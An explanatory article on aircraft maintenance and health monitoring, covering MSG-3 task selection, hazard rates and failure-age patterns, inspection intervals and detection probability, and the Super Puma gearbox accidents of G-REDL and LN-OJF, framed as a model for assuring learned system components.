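# Predictive maintenance and health monitoring of aircraft as a model for assuring complex machine systems

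## How airlines keep aircraft fit to fly

Aircraft maintenance is the servicing, inspection, repair and replacement of parts that keeps an aircraft safe to fly. In predictive maintenance, its newest form, engineers use sensor readings and repair records from many aircraft to estimate which part will need work and when, so that mechanics can deal with it before it fails. Airlines spent $94 billion on maintenance, repair and overhaul in 2023, about 11% of their expenses, and engines account for nearly half the cost of maintaining an aircraft. Rajamani's *Guidance for the Certification and Continued Airworthiness of IVHM Functions for Aviation* quotes these figures from the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body.

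Aircraft maintenance also interests people who want to assure learned components, which are parts of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from rules written by engineers. One example is a neural network that identifies a runway in a camera image. Aviation is a useful model because airlines use inspection, monitoring and the pooled experience of a fleet to keep very complex machines safe without knowing exactly when each part will fail. Aviation regulators have also had to decide how far to trust a monitoring system, and the same problem arises with neural networks, whose failures are hard to trace to a cause.

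### Failure and the signs before it

A functional failure occurs when a part no longer does what the system requires. A potential failure is a detectable condition that indicates a functional failure is approaching.

A bearing in a jet engine holds a fast-turning shaft in position while letting it spin with little friction. Heat and load slowly fatigue the bearing's surfaces until flakes of metal break away and wash into the oil. The flakes are a potential failure rather than a functional one, because the bearing still carries the shaft. The functional failure comes when the bearing can no longer hold the shaft within its design limits, which may happen well before anything snaps. IATA's *From Aircraft Health Monitoring to Aircraft Health Management* (2023) makes a similar distinction between a "failure" and a "fault", which is an anomaly that leaves the required output intact.

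### Four ways to look after a bearing

The oldest approach is to repair a part after it fails. This would be reckless for an engine bearing, but it suits a reading lamp and some equipment that comes in pairs. *Aviation Maintenance Management* (Kinnison and Siddiqui, 2013) gives the example of long-range radios, since most airliners carry two and need only one. Each airline keeps a minimum equipment list, which sets out the items that may be out of order at departure and how long each repair can wait, commonly 1, 3, 10 or 30 days.

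Under fixed-age replacement, which the industry calls "hard time", mechanics would remove every bearing after, say, 10,000 flight hours, regardless of its condition. Airlines still overhaul landing gear and discard the cartridges of engine fire extinguishers this way. Fixed intervals were the norm until well into the 1960s, when a study of failure patterns at United Airlines weakened the case for routine overhaul. The policy wastes sound bearings. A less obvious drawback is that mechanics sometimes introduce a fault when they take apart a healthy machine.

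On-condition maintenance means inspecting or measuring a part and replacing it only when it shows a potential failure. To monitor a bearing, for example, a mechanic checks the oil for metal at regular intervals. If the amount is within limits, the bearing stays in service until the next check.

In predictive maintenance, engineers also forecast when a part will reach its limit. For an engine bearing, they track the metal in the oil and the vibration of the shaft from flight to flight, and compare them with readings from other engines before their bearings failed. The airline can then replace the bearing during a planned stop. In practice, predictive maintenance is not clearly distinct from on-condition maintenance. IATA's definition of "condition-based maintenance", for instance, includes an estimate of remaining life, and IATA remarks that some of the competing labels reflect marketing more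 than any difference in concept.

In maintenance programmes of the 1970s, "condition monitoring" meant leaving a part in service, with no preventive work, until it failed. The term now suggests nearly the opposite, which can confuse newcomers.

None of these policies can make the bearing more reliable than its design allows. Kinnison and Siddiqui call this limit a part's "inherent reliability". If it is too low, the part must be redesigned.

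### Who decides what mechanics inspect

The list of inspections for a new type of aircraft has to be written before an airline receives the first one, when there is no service history to go on. In *Maintenance Review Boards, Maintenance Type Boards, and Original Equipment Manufacturer/Type Certificate Holder* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) looks to the manufacturer for knowledge of the design, to the airlines for knowledge of operations and repair, and to the regulators for knowledge of the rules.

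An industry steering committee appoints working groups of specialists, who analyse the aircraft system by system and propose maintenance tasks, according to the reference article *Maintenance Steering Group-3 (MSG-3)*. The manufacturer writes the results into a maintenance review board report, which it owns. The steering committee accepts the report and the FAA approves it. People in the industry call this whole process "the review board", but in the United States the maintenance review board itself consists only of FAA staff. Manufacturers may use another method that the FAA accepts, but they may not then call the result a review board programme.

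The report sets minimum requirements, which the manufacturer combines with certain mandatory limits in a maintenance planning document. Each airline builds its own programme from that document and submits it to its regulator. Two airlines flying the same model can therefore group and time the work differently. When an aircraft changes hands, the new owner often has to carry out a one-off "bridging" check to move it from one programme to the other.

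### From the consequence of a failure to a task

The working groups follow MSG-3, the third version of a procedure that airlines and manufacturers first wrote for the Boeing 747 in the late 1960s. They first identify what a system has to do for the aircraft, then look at individual parts.

At level 1 the analysts classify the consequence of each functional failure by asking whether the flight crew would notice it during normal duties and whether it affects safety. A bearing that lets its shaft run out of position would soon show up on the engine instruments, so the failure is evident. If the analysts judge that it could endanger the aircraft, they place it in category 5, for evident failures that affect safety. If the device meant to catch metal in the oil stops working, the engine runs as before and nobody notices in normal operation, so the failure is hidden. Hidden failures typically affect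 a protective or monitoring device. The analysts then have to consider what would happen if the bearing also began to break up. Category 8 is for hidden failures that affect safety when combined with another failure.

Level 2 goes from the cause of the failure to a scheduled task. The analysts work through the kinds of task available:

- lubrication or other servicing;
- an operational or visual check;
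- an inspection or functional check against a set limit;
- restoration of the part;
- discarding the part at a set age.

For the bearing, the cause is slow degradation under heat and pressure, which leaves metal in the oil. Rajamani's example of a suitable task is inspecting the oil system's chip detectors every 100 engine flight hours. If no task can keep the aircraft safe, the analysts recommend redesigning the system. Recent editions of MSG-3 add a level 3, where the analysts consider whether a monitoring system could take over a task.

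Choosing tasks this way seems to have saved a very large amount of labor. Rajamani cites a comparison by the United Airlines engineers Nowlan and Heap, in which major structural inspection took 4 million person-hours on the Douglas DC-8, first flown in 1958, and 66,000 on the much bigger Boeing 747. He credits the method with much of the difference. But the two aircraft were designed a decade apart, so the comparison cannot isolate the method's contribution.

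IATA thinks a lot of unnecessary work remains. It reports that for an average airline, more than 70% of scheduled fault-finding tasks find nothing, and it wants sensor data to replace part of that effort. The figure is weaker evidence of waste than it looks, because a check for a rare and dangerous failure should find nothing nearly every time. The value of such a check depends on how bad the failure would be. The figure does show how much labour a trustworthy monitor could save.

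### Limits that an airline may not change

Some requirements are separate from the tasks that the working groups choose. *Appendix H to Part 25* of the Code of Federal Regulations, which applies to large aircraft, requires the manufacturer's maintenance instructions to include a separate section of airworthiness limitations. The FAA itself approves this section, which lists mandatory replacement times, structural inspection intervals and related procedures.

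It also includes a limit on the flights or hours for which the engineering data behind the structural programme remain valid. The manufacturer supports that limit by repeatedly loading a full-size airframe on a test rig. Until the test is complete and the FAA has approved the limit, no aircraft in service may exceed half the number of cycles the test airframe has completed. For example, while the test stands at 40,000 simulated flights, no aircraft may fly more than 20,000.

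The legal force also differs. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Airworthiness limitations* rule, anyone who does work listed in an airworthiness limitations section must follow that section or an FAA-approved alternative. So an engine may contain a bearing that mechanics leave in place as long as its oil stays clean, and a turbine disc that they must scrap after a fixed number of flights even if it looks perfect.

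Tasks in categories 5 and 8 fall between these mandatory limits and the ordinary tasks. An airline can propose changes to most of its programme as it gains experience, but the FAA does not let it delete these tasks. Some of them also serve as a "certification maintenance requirement", a check that the designers' safety calculations depend on.

### One measurement, from sensor to mechanic

Most examples in this field involve four kinds of equipment. Temperature sensors in the gas stream show how hot an engine has to run to produce its thrust. Vibration sensors detect imbalance and damage in rotating parts, and the FAA has required airlines to monitor engine rotor imbalance since 1973. Magnetic chip detectors in the oil line catch metal flakes from bearings and gears. In helicopters, health and usage monitoring systems track vibration mainly in the transmission, the gears and shafts that drive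 the rotors.

Engineers divide the path from such a device to a repair into five stages: sensing, acquisition, transmission, analysis and action. In the late 2000s, Waters, then Rolls-Royce's chief engineer for health monitoring, described these stages for the Airbus A380's Trent 900 engine in *Engine Health Management*. A vibration reading from a shaft with a worn bearing would pass through them as follows.

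**Sensing.** The engine has about 25 permanent sensors, many of which also supply data to the engine controls and the pilots' displays. One vibration sensor registers slightly stronger shaking than it did last week.

**Acquisition.** An onboard computer saves the reading and the other sensor values in a small "snapshot" once each during take-off, climb and cruise. An unusual event, such as an engine exceeding its temperature limit, triggers a separate report with a short history of the key values. A summary follows at the end of the flight. The Trent 900 also has its own monitoring unit, which analyses vibration at each frequency to help identify bearing problems.

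The aircraft sends these reports in flight over ACARS, a digital message link that runs by radio or satellite. A report is typically about 3 kilobytes, roughly a page of plain text. According to the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, airlines usually set the system to pick the cheapest link available, trying short-range radio first, then satellite, then long-range radio.

Software on the ground checks that the reading is valid and corrects it for flight conditions, because a hot day or a reduced-thrust take-off changes the readings from a healthy engine. It then compares the corrected value with those from earlier flights. Rolls-Royce was already using neural networks for this step well over a decade ago. A human analyst had to confirm each abnormal result before the airline was told, because a false alarm can lead mechanics to open up a healthy engine.

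**Action.** Engineers work out the most likely physical cause and how soon to inspect the engine. Waters mentions an inspection within two or three flights for a sudden step in the readings, and one several weeks later for a gradual drift. The help desk fits the inspection into the airline's schedule, and a mechanic checks the chip detector or looks inside the engine with a borescope, a thin optical probe. If the engine later goes to a workshop, examining the dismantled bearing is the most direct way to test the analysis. Rajamani complains that people who build monitoring systems often overlook this link to the workshop.

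Waters reports that in 2008 this system "mitigated 75 per cent of potential civil engine in-flight events". He does not explain how the company counted events that did not happen, so the figure is best read as a manufacturer's estimate.

The short reports sent in flight contain only a small part of the data the sensors produce. A quick access recorder stores data from many systems over the whole flight, and mechanics download it between flights. According to the reference article *Aircraft Condition Monitoring System (ACMS)*, some airlines leave this to the pilots when the aircraft is away from base, and the pilots may send the file by mobile phone. Newer aircraft can transfer bulk data over a wireless link at the gate. Combining all this data with repair records is a separate business. Boeing (2026) announced an AI-powered platform called Dataliner in October, and Aviation Week's *Boeing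 Launches AI-Powered Data Platform For Digital Services* (2026) describes its purpose as connecting fragmented data.

"Real-time" engine monitoring is usually less immediate than the term suggests. *Engine Health Monitoring (EHM)* describes Rolls-Royce's current service for business jets, in which analysts examine the data after each flight. The standard service uses five data points per flight, while the advanced service can take one per second, or 21,600 over a six-hour flight. High-frequency vibration data, the most useful kind for judging a bearing's condition, covers the entire flight but reaches the analysts only after landing. Rolls-Royce describes live streaming only for engine runs on the ground. A delay of some hours hardly matters when damage grows over weeks, but the analysts would learn too late of damage that grows within a single flight. Safety then depends on cockpit warnings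 and the design of the engine.

That division of labour explains why Waters presents health monitoring mainly as a way to cut cost and disruption, on top of existing safety arrangements. But the US Code of Federal Regulations makes engine condition monitoring compulsory for some flights, including those of twin-engine aircraft on long routes far from any airport. These aircraft must be able to reach an airport on a single engine, so the monitoring procedures have to establish before departure that each engine could deliver the power needed to divert.

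## When age predicts failure and when it does not

An airline has little reason to monitor a part that always fails at about the same age, because mechanics can replace it shortly before then. Fixed-age replacement depends on parts failing this way. Engineers at United Airlines found that most of the equipment they studied did not, but some parts do, including a few of those whose failure would be most dangerous.

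### The hazard rate

The hazard rate is the rate at which parts that have survived to a given age fail at that age. Suppose an airline puts 1,000 pumps into service and 400 are still working after 8,000 flight hours. If 4 of those 400 fail during the next 100 hours, the hazard rate at that age is 1% per 100 hours, or 1 in 10,000 per hour. The 600 pumps that failed earlier do not enter the calculation. Life insurers calculate death rates in the same way, by counting deaths among people who have reached a given age. United borrowed the technique from them, according to the US Navy's *RCM Handbook*. (RCM is reliability-centered maintenance, the approach that grew out of United's work.)

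Engineers often use the Weibull distribution to describe how the hazard rate changes with age:

h(t) = (b/n)(t/n)^(b−1)

In the Weibull model, the share of parts that survive to age t, measured in flight hours for example, is exp(−(t/n)^b). The scale, n, is the age by which about 63% of the parts have failed. The shape, b, determines whether the hazard rate falls, stays level or rises as the parts get older.

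If n is 10,000 flight hours and b = 1, the exponent b − 1 is zero, so the hazard rate is 100 failures per million hours at any age. If b = 3 with the same n, the hazard rate is (3/10,000)(t/10,000)². It rises a hundredfold, from 3 failures per million hours at an age of 1,000 hours to 300 per million at 10,000 hours.

If b is less than 1, the hazard rate falls with age. This happens when some parts have manufacturing defects or are badly installed. These parts fail early, so most of the parts that remain are sound.

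The table applies these formulas to replacement. The last two columns compare an airline that replaces a part only when it fails with one that also replaces every part that reaches 5,000 hours.

| Shape | Chance that a new part fails in its next 1,000 hours | Same, for a 5,000-hour part | Same, for a 10,000-hour part | Failures per 100,000 hours, replacing only on failure | Failures per 100,000 hours, also replacing at 5,000 hours |
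|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0.5 | 27% | 6.5% | 4.8% | 5 | 16 |
| b = 1 | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% | 10 | 10 |
| b = 3 | 0.1% | 8.7% | 28% | 11 | 2.4 |

When b = 3, early replacement prevents nearly four-fifths of the failures, although the airline uses almost twice as many parts. When b = 1, the airline uses two and a half times as many parts and prevents no failures. When b = 0.5, early replacement triples the number of failures, because mechanics keep replacing parts that have survived early use with new ones, which are more likely to fail.

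Engineers call failures "random" when they occur at a constant hazard rate. The word can mislead, because it means only that a part's age does not help to predict its failure. A bearing that fails "randomly" in this sense may still give warning by shedding metal into the oil for weeks beforehand.

### Six patterns at United Airlines

In 1961 a committee of FAA and airline representatives questioned fixed overhaul intervals, concluding that "reliability and overhaul time control are not necessarily directly associated topics". Tim Allen, an analyst at the US Navy's submarine maintenance planning office, quotes the finding in Reliabilityweb's *U.S. Navy Analysis of Submarine Maintenance Data*.

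When United's engineers took engines apart for repair, they found worn components in some and good components in others. They returned engines to service after minimal repair to see how they would perform, and some engines with good components were less reliable than engines with worn ones.

Nowlan and Heap's *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (1978), a report for the US Department of Defense (AD-A066579), distinguishes six patterns in how an item's chance of failure changes with age. The *RCM Handbook* gives the sample as 139 aircraft components and pieces of equipment, and *Failure probability curves*, an article from the lubrication engineers' society STLE, dates the data to 1968. AVweb's *The Savvy Aviator #47* specifies that the finding concerns nonstructural components, which excludes the airframe itself.

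| Pattern | How the hazard rate changes with age | Share of United's items |
|---|---|---|
| A ("bathtub") | High when new, then level, then a marked rise | 4% |
| B | Level or nearly so, then a marked rise | 2% |
| C | A slow, steady rise with no distinct wear-out age | 5% |
| D | Low when new, then a quick rise to a level rate | 7% |
| E | Level throughout | 14% |
| F | High when new, then a fall to a level rate | 68% |

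Only 6% of the items, those in patterns A and B, have an identifiable age at which the hazard rate turns sharply upwards. The usual summary that 11% of the items wore out also counts pattern C. An age limit might help in all three patterns, but in C no particular age stands out as the right time to replace the part. Only about 15 of the 139 items followed any of these patterns, and about three followed pattern B.

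The other 89% are often called "random". Ron Moore and Doug Plucknette, two maintenance consultants writing for Reliabilityweb, object to that label because the risk in pattern F does depend on age and is highest when the part is new. Patterns A and F together cover 72% of United's items. So for most of the sample, a routine overhaul risked the same harm as early replacement in the b = 0.5 example.

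How much harm it did is harder to establish, because that depends on how high the early peak is and how long it lasts, and the published curves have no time scale. Moore and Plucknette suggest that the early period might last one day for an electronic instrument, 30 days for a bearing and a year for a transformer, but these figures are illustrations, not measurements.

### The same question on ships and submarines

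United's result would be of limited use if it reflected only one airline's equipment in one decade. It can be compared with four later studies: Broberg's 1973 study of aircraft and the US Navy's studies of its own equipment in the early 1980s, 1993 and 2001. The table groups the six patterns by what they imply for maintenance. Early failures have their own row because pattern A has both an early peak and a wear-out age.

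| | United | Broberg, 1973 | Navy, early 1980s | Navy, 1993 | Navy submarines, 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable wear-out age (A, B) | 6% | 4% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Slow, steady rise (C) | 5% | 4% | 3% | none listed | 17% |
| No wear-out seen (D, E, F) | 89% | 92% | 77% | 93% | 71% |
| Early failures (A, F) | 72% | 69% | 32% | 39% | 8% |

In all five studies, most items showed no wear-out, so that part of United's result holds up well. But the share of items with an identifiable wear-out age ranged from 4% to 20%, and Allen attributes the highest figure partly to corrosion at sea. An airline or factory would therefore be guessing if it assumed that United's 6% or 11% applied to its own equipment.

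Early failures vary most, and much of that variation probably comes from the records. Navy crews test and run in new equipment before a vessel enters service, and the submarine database contained no failures from that trial period. Workmanship may also matter. In Reliabilityweb's *RCM, the Navy Way for Optimal Submarine Operations*, Allen reports that Jack Nicholas, who pioneered these methods in the Navy, credits detailed overhaul procedures with preventing many early failures on submarines. If Nicholas is right, more careful work could have reduced the 72% at United.

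The submarine study is the best documented of the five and shows how much judgement goes into calling a curve flat. Allen's office analysed 52 types of component, from ship's whistles to turbine generators. For each type, the analysts divided the number of failures in each year of age by the number of components that had been in service at that age, then fitted a line through the results. They counted a steady rise as wear-out only if the annual failure rate grew by more than 0.3 percentage points a year and age explained at least 10% of the variation. A component whose failure rate climbed from 10% to 15% a year over two decades would therefore have counted as flat. The cut-off is reasonable for deciding whether an overhaul is worth its cost, but it is a poor basis for claiming that a component does not age.

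### How a flat curve can hide wear-out

All these studies covered equipment that was already being maintained. If mechanics overhaul every pump at 5,000 hours, the records contain nothing about pumps at 7,000. In the example with b = 3, only 12% of parts fail before 5,000 hours, so an overhaul at that age keeps the steepest part of the curve out of the data. According to the Navy's *RCM Handbook*, some items in patterns D, E and F left service before wear-out became evident, perhaps because they were overhauled or upgraded, so the patterns do not show that these items would never wear out. More generally, good maintenance prevents serious failures and so leaves little data on them.

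Maintainers can test a longer overhaul interval by extending it in steps and checking whether failures increase. The Navy had in effect done this already, since most of the submarine components with no sign of wear-out once had overhaul intervals half as long. The old limits were evidently too cautious. Allen still warns against projecting beyond observed ages, and he calls the money saved by cancelling overhauls "cost avoidance" because a later rise in failures could use up some of it.

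A second difficulty is that complex equipment combines many kinds of failure. An electronic box, for example, might have 100 parts, each of which wears out with b = 3. The box rarely fails at first because all its parts are new. Mechanics then replace each part as it fails, so the parts gradually come to differ in age and the box's failure rate becomes nearly constant. An analyst who looked only at the box would see pattern D, even though every part wears out.

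Allen's office found a real case of age-related failure in a desurger, a device that smooths out pressure surges in a pipe. When the analysts reset its age only after a scheduled overhaul, they saw a slow, steady rise in failures. When they also reset the age after certain unscheduled repairs and part replacements, the curve changed to pattern B. The cause was a rubber bladder whose failure rate rose sharply at 133 months. Allen attributes the difference to the first method counting some devices as old although they had already received new parts. In such cases, he recommends replacing only the part that ages.

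Redundancy can have the opposite effect and make a system age when its parts do not. Suppose an aircraft has two radios, each with a constant hazard rate of 1 in 10,000 per hour. When both work, the chance of losing both in the next 1,000 hours is about 0.9%. After 5,000 hours without a check, if at least one radio still works, the chance of losing all radio service in the next 1,000 hours is about 5.8%. Replacing both radios would bring the chance back to about 0.9%, but so would testing them and repairing any that had failed.

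The percentages also weight every item equally. A reading lamp would count as much as a landing-gear actuator, so the share of items that wear out is a poor estimate of how much of the danger comes from wear-out.

That matters most for the airframe, which United's six patterns do not cover. Airframes age because each flight bends and pressurises them, and because moisture corrodes them. The Flight Safety Foundation (1990) describes extra inspections for airliners that fly beyond their design life. It also lists proposed mandatory modifications, 74 for Boeing 727s approaching about 60,000 flight hours and 56 for Boeing 737s at about 75,000.

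Nowlan and Heap's comparison of the Douglas DC-8 with the Boeing 747 also concerns structures. Major structural inspections of the DC-8 took more than 4 million person-hours before the interval for the first heavy inspections reached 20,000 flight hours. On the 747, United reached the same interval with 66,000 person-hours, about a sixtieth of the labour. These figures cover only the work done up to that point and are not annual or lifetime totals. The comparison is good evidence that airlines had been opening up young airframes far more often than was necessary to learn how they aged.

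By 2004 the FAA required inspections of every structurally significant item on all 747s, including old ones (*Airworthiness Directives; Boeing Model 747 Series Airplanes*, 2004). Each item's inspections had to reach a minimum "damage tolerance rating", a measure of how likely inspectors are to find damage before it becomes dangerous.

### Which parts still have fixed lives

Allen gives three conditions for replacing or overhauling a part at a set age. The failure must be related to age, its probability must rise at an identifiable age, and a large proportion of the parts must survive to that age, since an age limit protects very few parts if most have already failed.

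The work must also restore the part, and it may not. An engineer found that another overhaul would bring little improvement to one submarine air dehydrator, even though it had looked like a good candidate because it failed more often as it aged. He based this on a comparison of previously overhauled units with new ones.

NASA's (2008) maintenance guide for its buildings and equipment lists the physical processes for which fixed maintenance intervals still make sense: abrasion, erosion, corrosion, fatigue and embrittlement. Even for these processes, fixed intervals can fail if lifetimes vary too much. In a test included in the guide, 30 identical ball bearings ran until fatigue destroyed them, and their lives varied so widely that NASA rules out any effective replacement schedule based on time. A limit early enough to catch the weak bearings would have discarded many others with most of their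 life left.

The case for replacing a part at a fixed age is even weaker when a test can reveal damage in time. The Navy used to replace the hydraulic cylinders in the torpedo tubes of its Trident submarines every 160 months. Allen's colleague found no relation between the cylinders' age and their failures, most of which were slow leaks that had not yet stopped the tube from working. Periodic pressure and timing tests already caught the leaks early enough to repair them. The engineer cancelled the replacements, avoiding $2.3 million in costs.

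Turbine discs, by contrast, need a life limit. A disc holds the blades of an engine's turbine and spins at very high speed, and if it bursts, the engine casing may not stop the pieces. Fatigue damage builds up each time the engine heats, accelerates and cools, so manufacturers set the limit in flights, not years. Cracks can also be very hard to find while the disc is inside the engine, so an airline cannot safely wait for a potential failure. The limit has to fall well before even the weakest discs are likely to break.

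Under the Weibull formula with b = 3, keeping the chance of failure before retirement to one in a million means scrapping a part at 1% of its scale, n. A disc with a limit of 10,000 flights would need a scale of a million flights. If manufacturing is consistent enough that lifetimes cluster more tightly, with b = 6, the disc can stay in service until 10% of its scale. Nearly every disc that reaches its limit is still sound, but mechanics scrap them all because nobody has a reliable way to identify the few that are not.

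Mechanics discard the explosive cartridge in an engine fire extinguisher at a fixed age because they cannot fully test it without using it up. Landing gear has a fixed life because it bears heavy repeated loads and can corrode in places that are hard to see until someone takes it apart. When a part's failure poses no danger, the reason for a fixed life is purely financial. It makes sense if the part has a clear wear-out age and an unexpected failure costs much more than an early replacement.

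An engine bearing fatigues just as a disc does, but it doesn't have to be replaced at a fixed age as long as mechanics check the oil often enough to detect the metal it sheds.

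## The interval between detectable damage and failure

How often mechanics need to check the oil depends on the bearing's warning interval, the time or use between the first detectable sign of damage and functional failure. In maintenance texts, this is the P-F interval, after "potential failure" and "functional failure". If metal appears in the oil 1,000 flight hours before a bearing fails, and mechanics check every 2,000 hours, half of all failing bearings will go from healthy to failed between two checks, even if every check is perfect.

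A part can have several warning intervals, because the interval depends on how the part fails and how people look for damage. Oil analysis can give a longer interval than a magnetic chip detector for the same bearing, because a laboratory can find microscopic metal in an oil sample before the bearing sheds flakes large enough for the detector to register. If the bearing cracks instead of flaking, either method may give less warning, or none.

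### Setting the time between checks

For a crack, the warning interval is the time it takes to grow from the smallest size inspectors can find to the critical size, at which the part can no longer carry its required load. Suppose inspectors can find a crack 1 mm long, the critical size is 16 mm, and the crack doubles in length every 250 flight hours. The interval is then four doublings, or 1,000 flight hours.

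Cracks tend to grow faster as they get longer, so most of the growth comes late. After 500 hours, the crack in this example is still only 4 mm long. An instrument twice as sensitive, able to find a 0.5 mm crack, would add only 250 hours of warning.

*Report on the accident to Aerospatiale (Eurocopter) AS332 L2 Super Puma*, by the British air accident inspectors Jarvis and Sleight (2011), quotes a US rule from 1980 that applies this reasoning to large helicopters. Under the rule's "failsafe evaluation", the manufacturer determines how long a partial failure takes to go from "readily detectable" to the point where the structure can only just carry the highest load expected in service. The interval ends there, before the part breaks, because no margin is left. The manufacturer then has to show that the interval is long enough, given the inspection schedule, to make a catastrophic failure "extremely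 remote", meaning less than one in 10 million flight hours.

The probability of detection is the chance that a single inspection will find damage that is present. Suppose it is 90%, the warning interval is 1,000 hours and mechanics check every 500 hours. Two checks then fall inside the interval, and the chance that both miss the damage is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. This assumes the checks are independent, so that a miss at the first does not make a miss at the second more likely. With one check in the interval, the chance of missing the damage is 10%, and with four it is 0.01%.

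These figures are one reason maintenance planners want several checks inside the interval. Another is that damage may become detectable just after a check. The second chance to find it then comes almost 1,000 hours later, when the part is about to fail and there may be no time to act.

Planners also have to work from the shortest plausible interval, not the average. If damage in some parts takes only 400 hours to become critical, a 500-hour inspection schedule will leave a fifth of those parts to fail without any inspection, and the rest will get just one. In total, inspectors would miss 28% of the damage in these parts.

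A single probability of detection also leaves out the effect of crack size. Inspectors might have a 50% chance of finding the crack at the first check, when it is small, and a 98% chance at the second. The chance of missing it twice is still 1%, but nearly all the protection now comes from the second check.

### When one cause defeats every check

The weakest assumption in such a calculation is often that repeated inspections are independent. If a probe cannot reach the back of a bolt hole, inspectors will miss a crack there however often they look.

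The table compares three cases in which a single check finds 90% of cracks. In the middle row, the method can never detect 5% of cracks, and inspectors find about 95% of the rest at each check.

| Why checks miss cracks | Missed after one check | After two | After four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance alone, so misses are independent | 10% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Half the misses are cracks the method cannot detect | 10% | 5.3% | 5.0% |
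| All the misses are cracks the method cannot detect | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The first column is the same in all three rows, so inspectors would have to examine each test piece more than once to find out which row applies. When the same cause makes every inspection miss a crack, more inspections of the same kind add cost and false confidence. Only a method that can detect the remaining cracks will reduce the risk.

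### What the designers of the Super Puma expected

The Super Puma is a large helicopter that oil companies use to take workers to offshore platforms. Its main gearbox reduces the speed of the engines to the much lower speed of the rotor. In the last stage of the gearbox, eight "planet" gears roll between a central gear and an outer ring. The inside of each planet gear is also the track for the rollers of its bearing, so damage to the track is damage to the gear. If one planet gear breaks, the pieces can jam the others and burst the casing, and the rotor then comes off.

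On an earlier model, the AS332 L1, the planet gear bearings sometimes spalled, meaning that their surfaces flaked away under repeated rolling loads. Spalling got worse gradually, released many particles and did not threaten the gearbox in the short term. The designers of the next model, the AS332 L2, assumed that its planet gears would deteriorate in the same way. Certification tests gave this assumption limited support by showing that, when a bearing degraded slowly, the chip detector next to the planet gears collected enough metal to give adequate warning at the planned inspection interval.

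The manufacturer, Eurocopter (now Airbus Helicopters), certified the planet gears under the rule's alternative to the failsafe evaluation, which required it to show that fatigue failure was extremely remote before the gears reached their replacement age. Its calculations concerned fatigue in the gear teeth and gave an unlimited life, but it set a limit of 6,600 flight hours because earlier models had shown wear.

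Under the "safe life" approach, a part should be retired before a dangerous crack forms. A damage-tolerant part can carry its loads with a crack or other damage for long enough that an inspection will find it. In practice, operators could keep a flaking gear in service until the debris reached a set limit, which makes sense only if the gear tolerates damage. Accident Investigation Board Norway's *Report on the air accident near Turøy, Øygarden Municipality, Hordaland County, Norway* (2018) describes the assembly as "certified to a safe life but operated as damage tolerant". The manufacturer had experience of flaking gears to support this practice but had never shown that the gears met the requirements for damage tolerance.

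### G-REDL: one particle in 36 hours

On 1 April 2009, the gearbox of G-REDL, an AS332 L2 helicopter flying to Aberdeen, broke up over the North Sea. All 16 people on board died. A fatigue crack had split one of the planet gears.

The health monitoring system had recorded 667 chip warnings on 24 March, but the ground station showed no alert because the data card had not closed down correctly. The investigators could not explain why there were so many warnings. On 25 March the operator's engineers did see an alert. They inspected the detectors and at first found nothing, but later that day one of them found a single particle, 2.88 mm by 0.8 mm, on the detector beside the planet gears.

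He did not think it unusual, because mechanics had replaced the rotor head on 1 March and the same job had left metal particles in other helicopters. The operator still began planning to replace the gearbox and telephoned the manufacturer. The operator and the manufacturer later gave different accounts of the conversation. The manufacturer's specialist believed that the metal came from the lower part of the gearbox, and his colleagues assumed that the operator had already done the checks in the maintenance manual.

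The manual required mechanics to open the planet gear module and collect any particles inside, but the engineers instead compared a particle found in the gearbox with the written descriptions on a general task card that had no pictures. They decided that it was silver or cadmium plating, which was listed on the card as "unimportant", and cancelled the gearbox replacement. Laboratory examination after the accident showed that the particle had come from the bearing track of the gear that broke.

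As a precaution, the engineers inspected the chip detectors each time the helicopter returned to Aberdeen, and they found no more metal. The gearbox failed 36 flight hours after the particle was discovered.

Jarvis and Sleight identify a ring of magnets below the planet gears as one reason there was so little debris to find. The designers had added the ring to keep debris out of the lower gearbox, but it also kept debris away from the chip detector there. Only part of the oil flowed past the detector beside the planet gears. Mechanics could not see what the ring had caught without removing the module.

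Recognising the particle as steel might not have saved the helicopter. For one small steel particle, the manual called for 25 flight hours of "close monitoring", which is similar to what the engineers did anyway. Opening the module was the better opportunity because, according to Jarvis and Sleight, the magnets may have held more debris.

The clean checks after 25 March were also far from independent, because they used the same detectors in the same flow of oil, with the same magnets in the way. Vibration monitoring did not provide an independent check either. The system had no alert limits for bearings, and some of its bearing calculations used the wrong speeds. These faults were probably not decisive, since a later analysis by GE Aviation with a more advanced method also found no sign of the damage. Between the accident and August 2010, vibration data showed no change in any case of spalling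 on this bearing track.

The health monitoring system recorded more chip warnings about three minutes before the gearbox lost oil pressure. The pilots could not see them because this detector had no cockpit display, and by then the gear was already breaking up.

### LN-OJF: a crack that shed too little metal

On 29 April 2016, an EC 225 LP helicopter, registration LN-OJF, lost its main rotor near Turøy, on the Norwegian coast. All 13 people on board died. The EC 225 LP is a later Super Puma with a nearly identical gearbox, and a planet gear had again split from fatigue. Regulators had ordered the ring of magnets removed after the earlier accident, so this gearbox did not have one. The investigators found no maintenance error by the operator that had contributed to the accident.

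The crack started at a microscopic pit in the bearing track, ran below the surface, turned into the body of the gear and split it. The designers would have expected such a crack to turn back towards the surface and release metal flakes. Accident Investigation Board Norway could not fully explain why this one behaved differently.

The manufacturer had taken apart and inspected the planet gear module 260 flight hours before the accident and apparently found no damage to the gears. The Board therefore concludes that the crack developed in at most 260 hours. Mechanics inspected the chip detectors six times in that period, most recently about 15 hours before the accident, and found no metal.

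Six independent checks, each with a 90% chance of detecting damage, would all miss it only once in a million times. So if the damage was present throughout, the main problem must have been a very low chance of detection at each check rather than the number of checks.

A test that Airbus Helicopters began after the G-REDL accident found that the chip detectors caught only 12% of the metal that the planet gears released. Flaking on LN-OJF's gear released metal with a surface area of 28 mm² before the final break-up. The manual required mechanics to remove the gearbox once they had collected 50 mm² of metal or found one sufficiently large particle. At 12% efficiency, the gear would have had to shed more than 400 mm² to reach the 50 mm² limit, about 15 times what it did shed.

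The same detector can work well for ordinary spalling if the gear sheds many particles. If each particle has an independent 12% chance of capture, the chance of catching at least one is 92% with 20 particles but 32% with three. Airbus Helicopters could therefore have been right to consider the system sufficient for "classical" spalling. The Board objected that 12% is inadequate when failure of the monitored part can bring down the helicopter.

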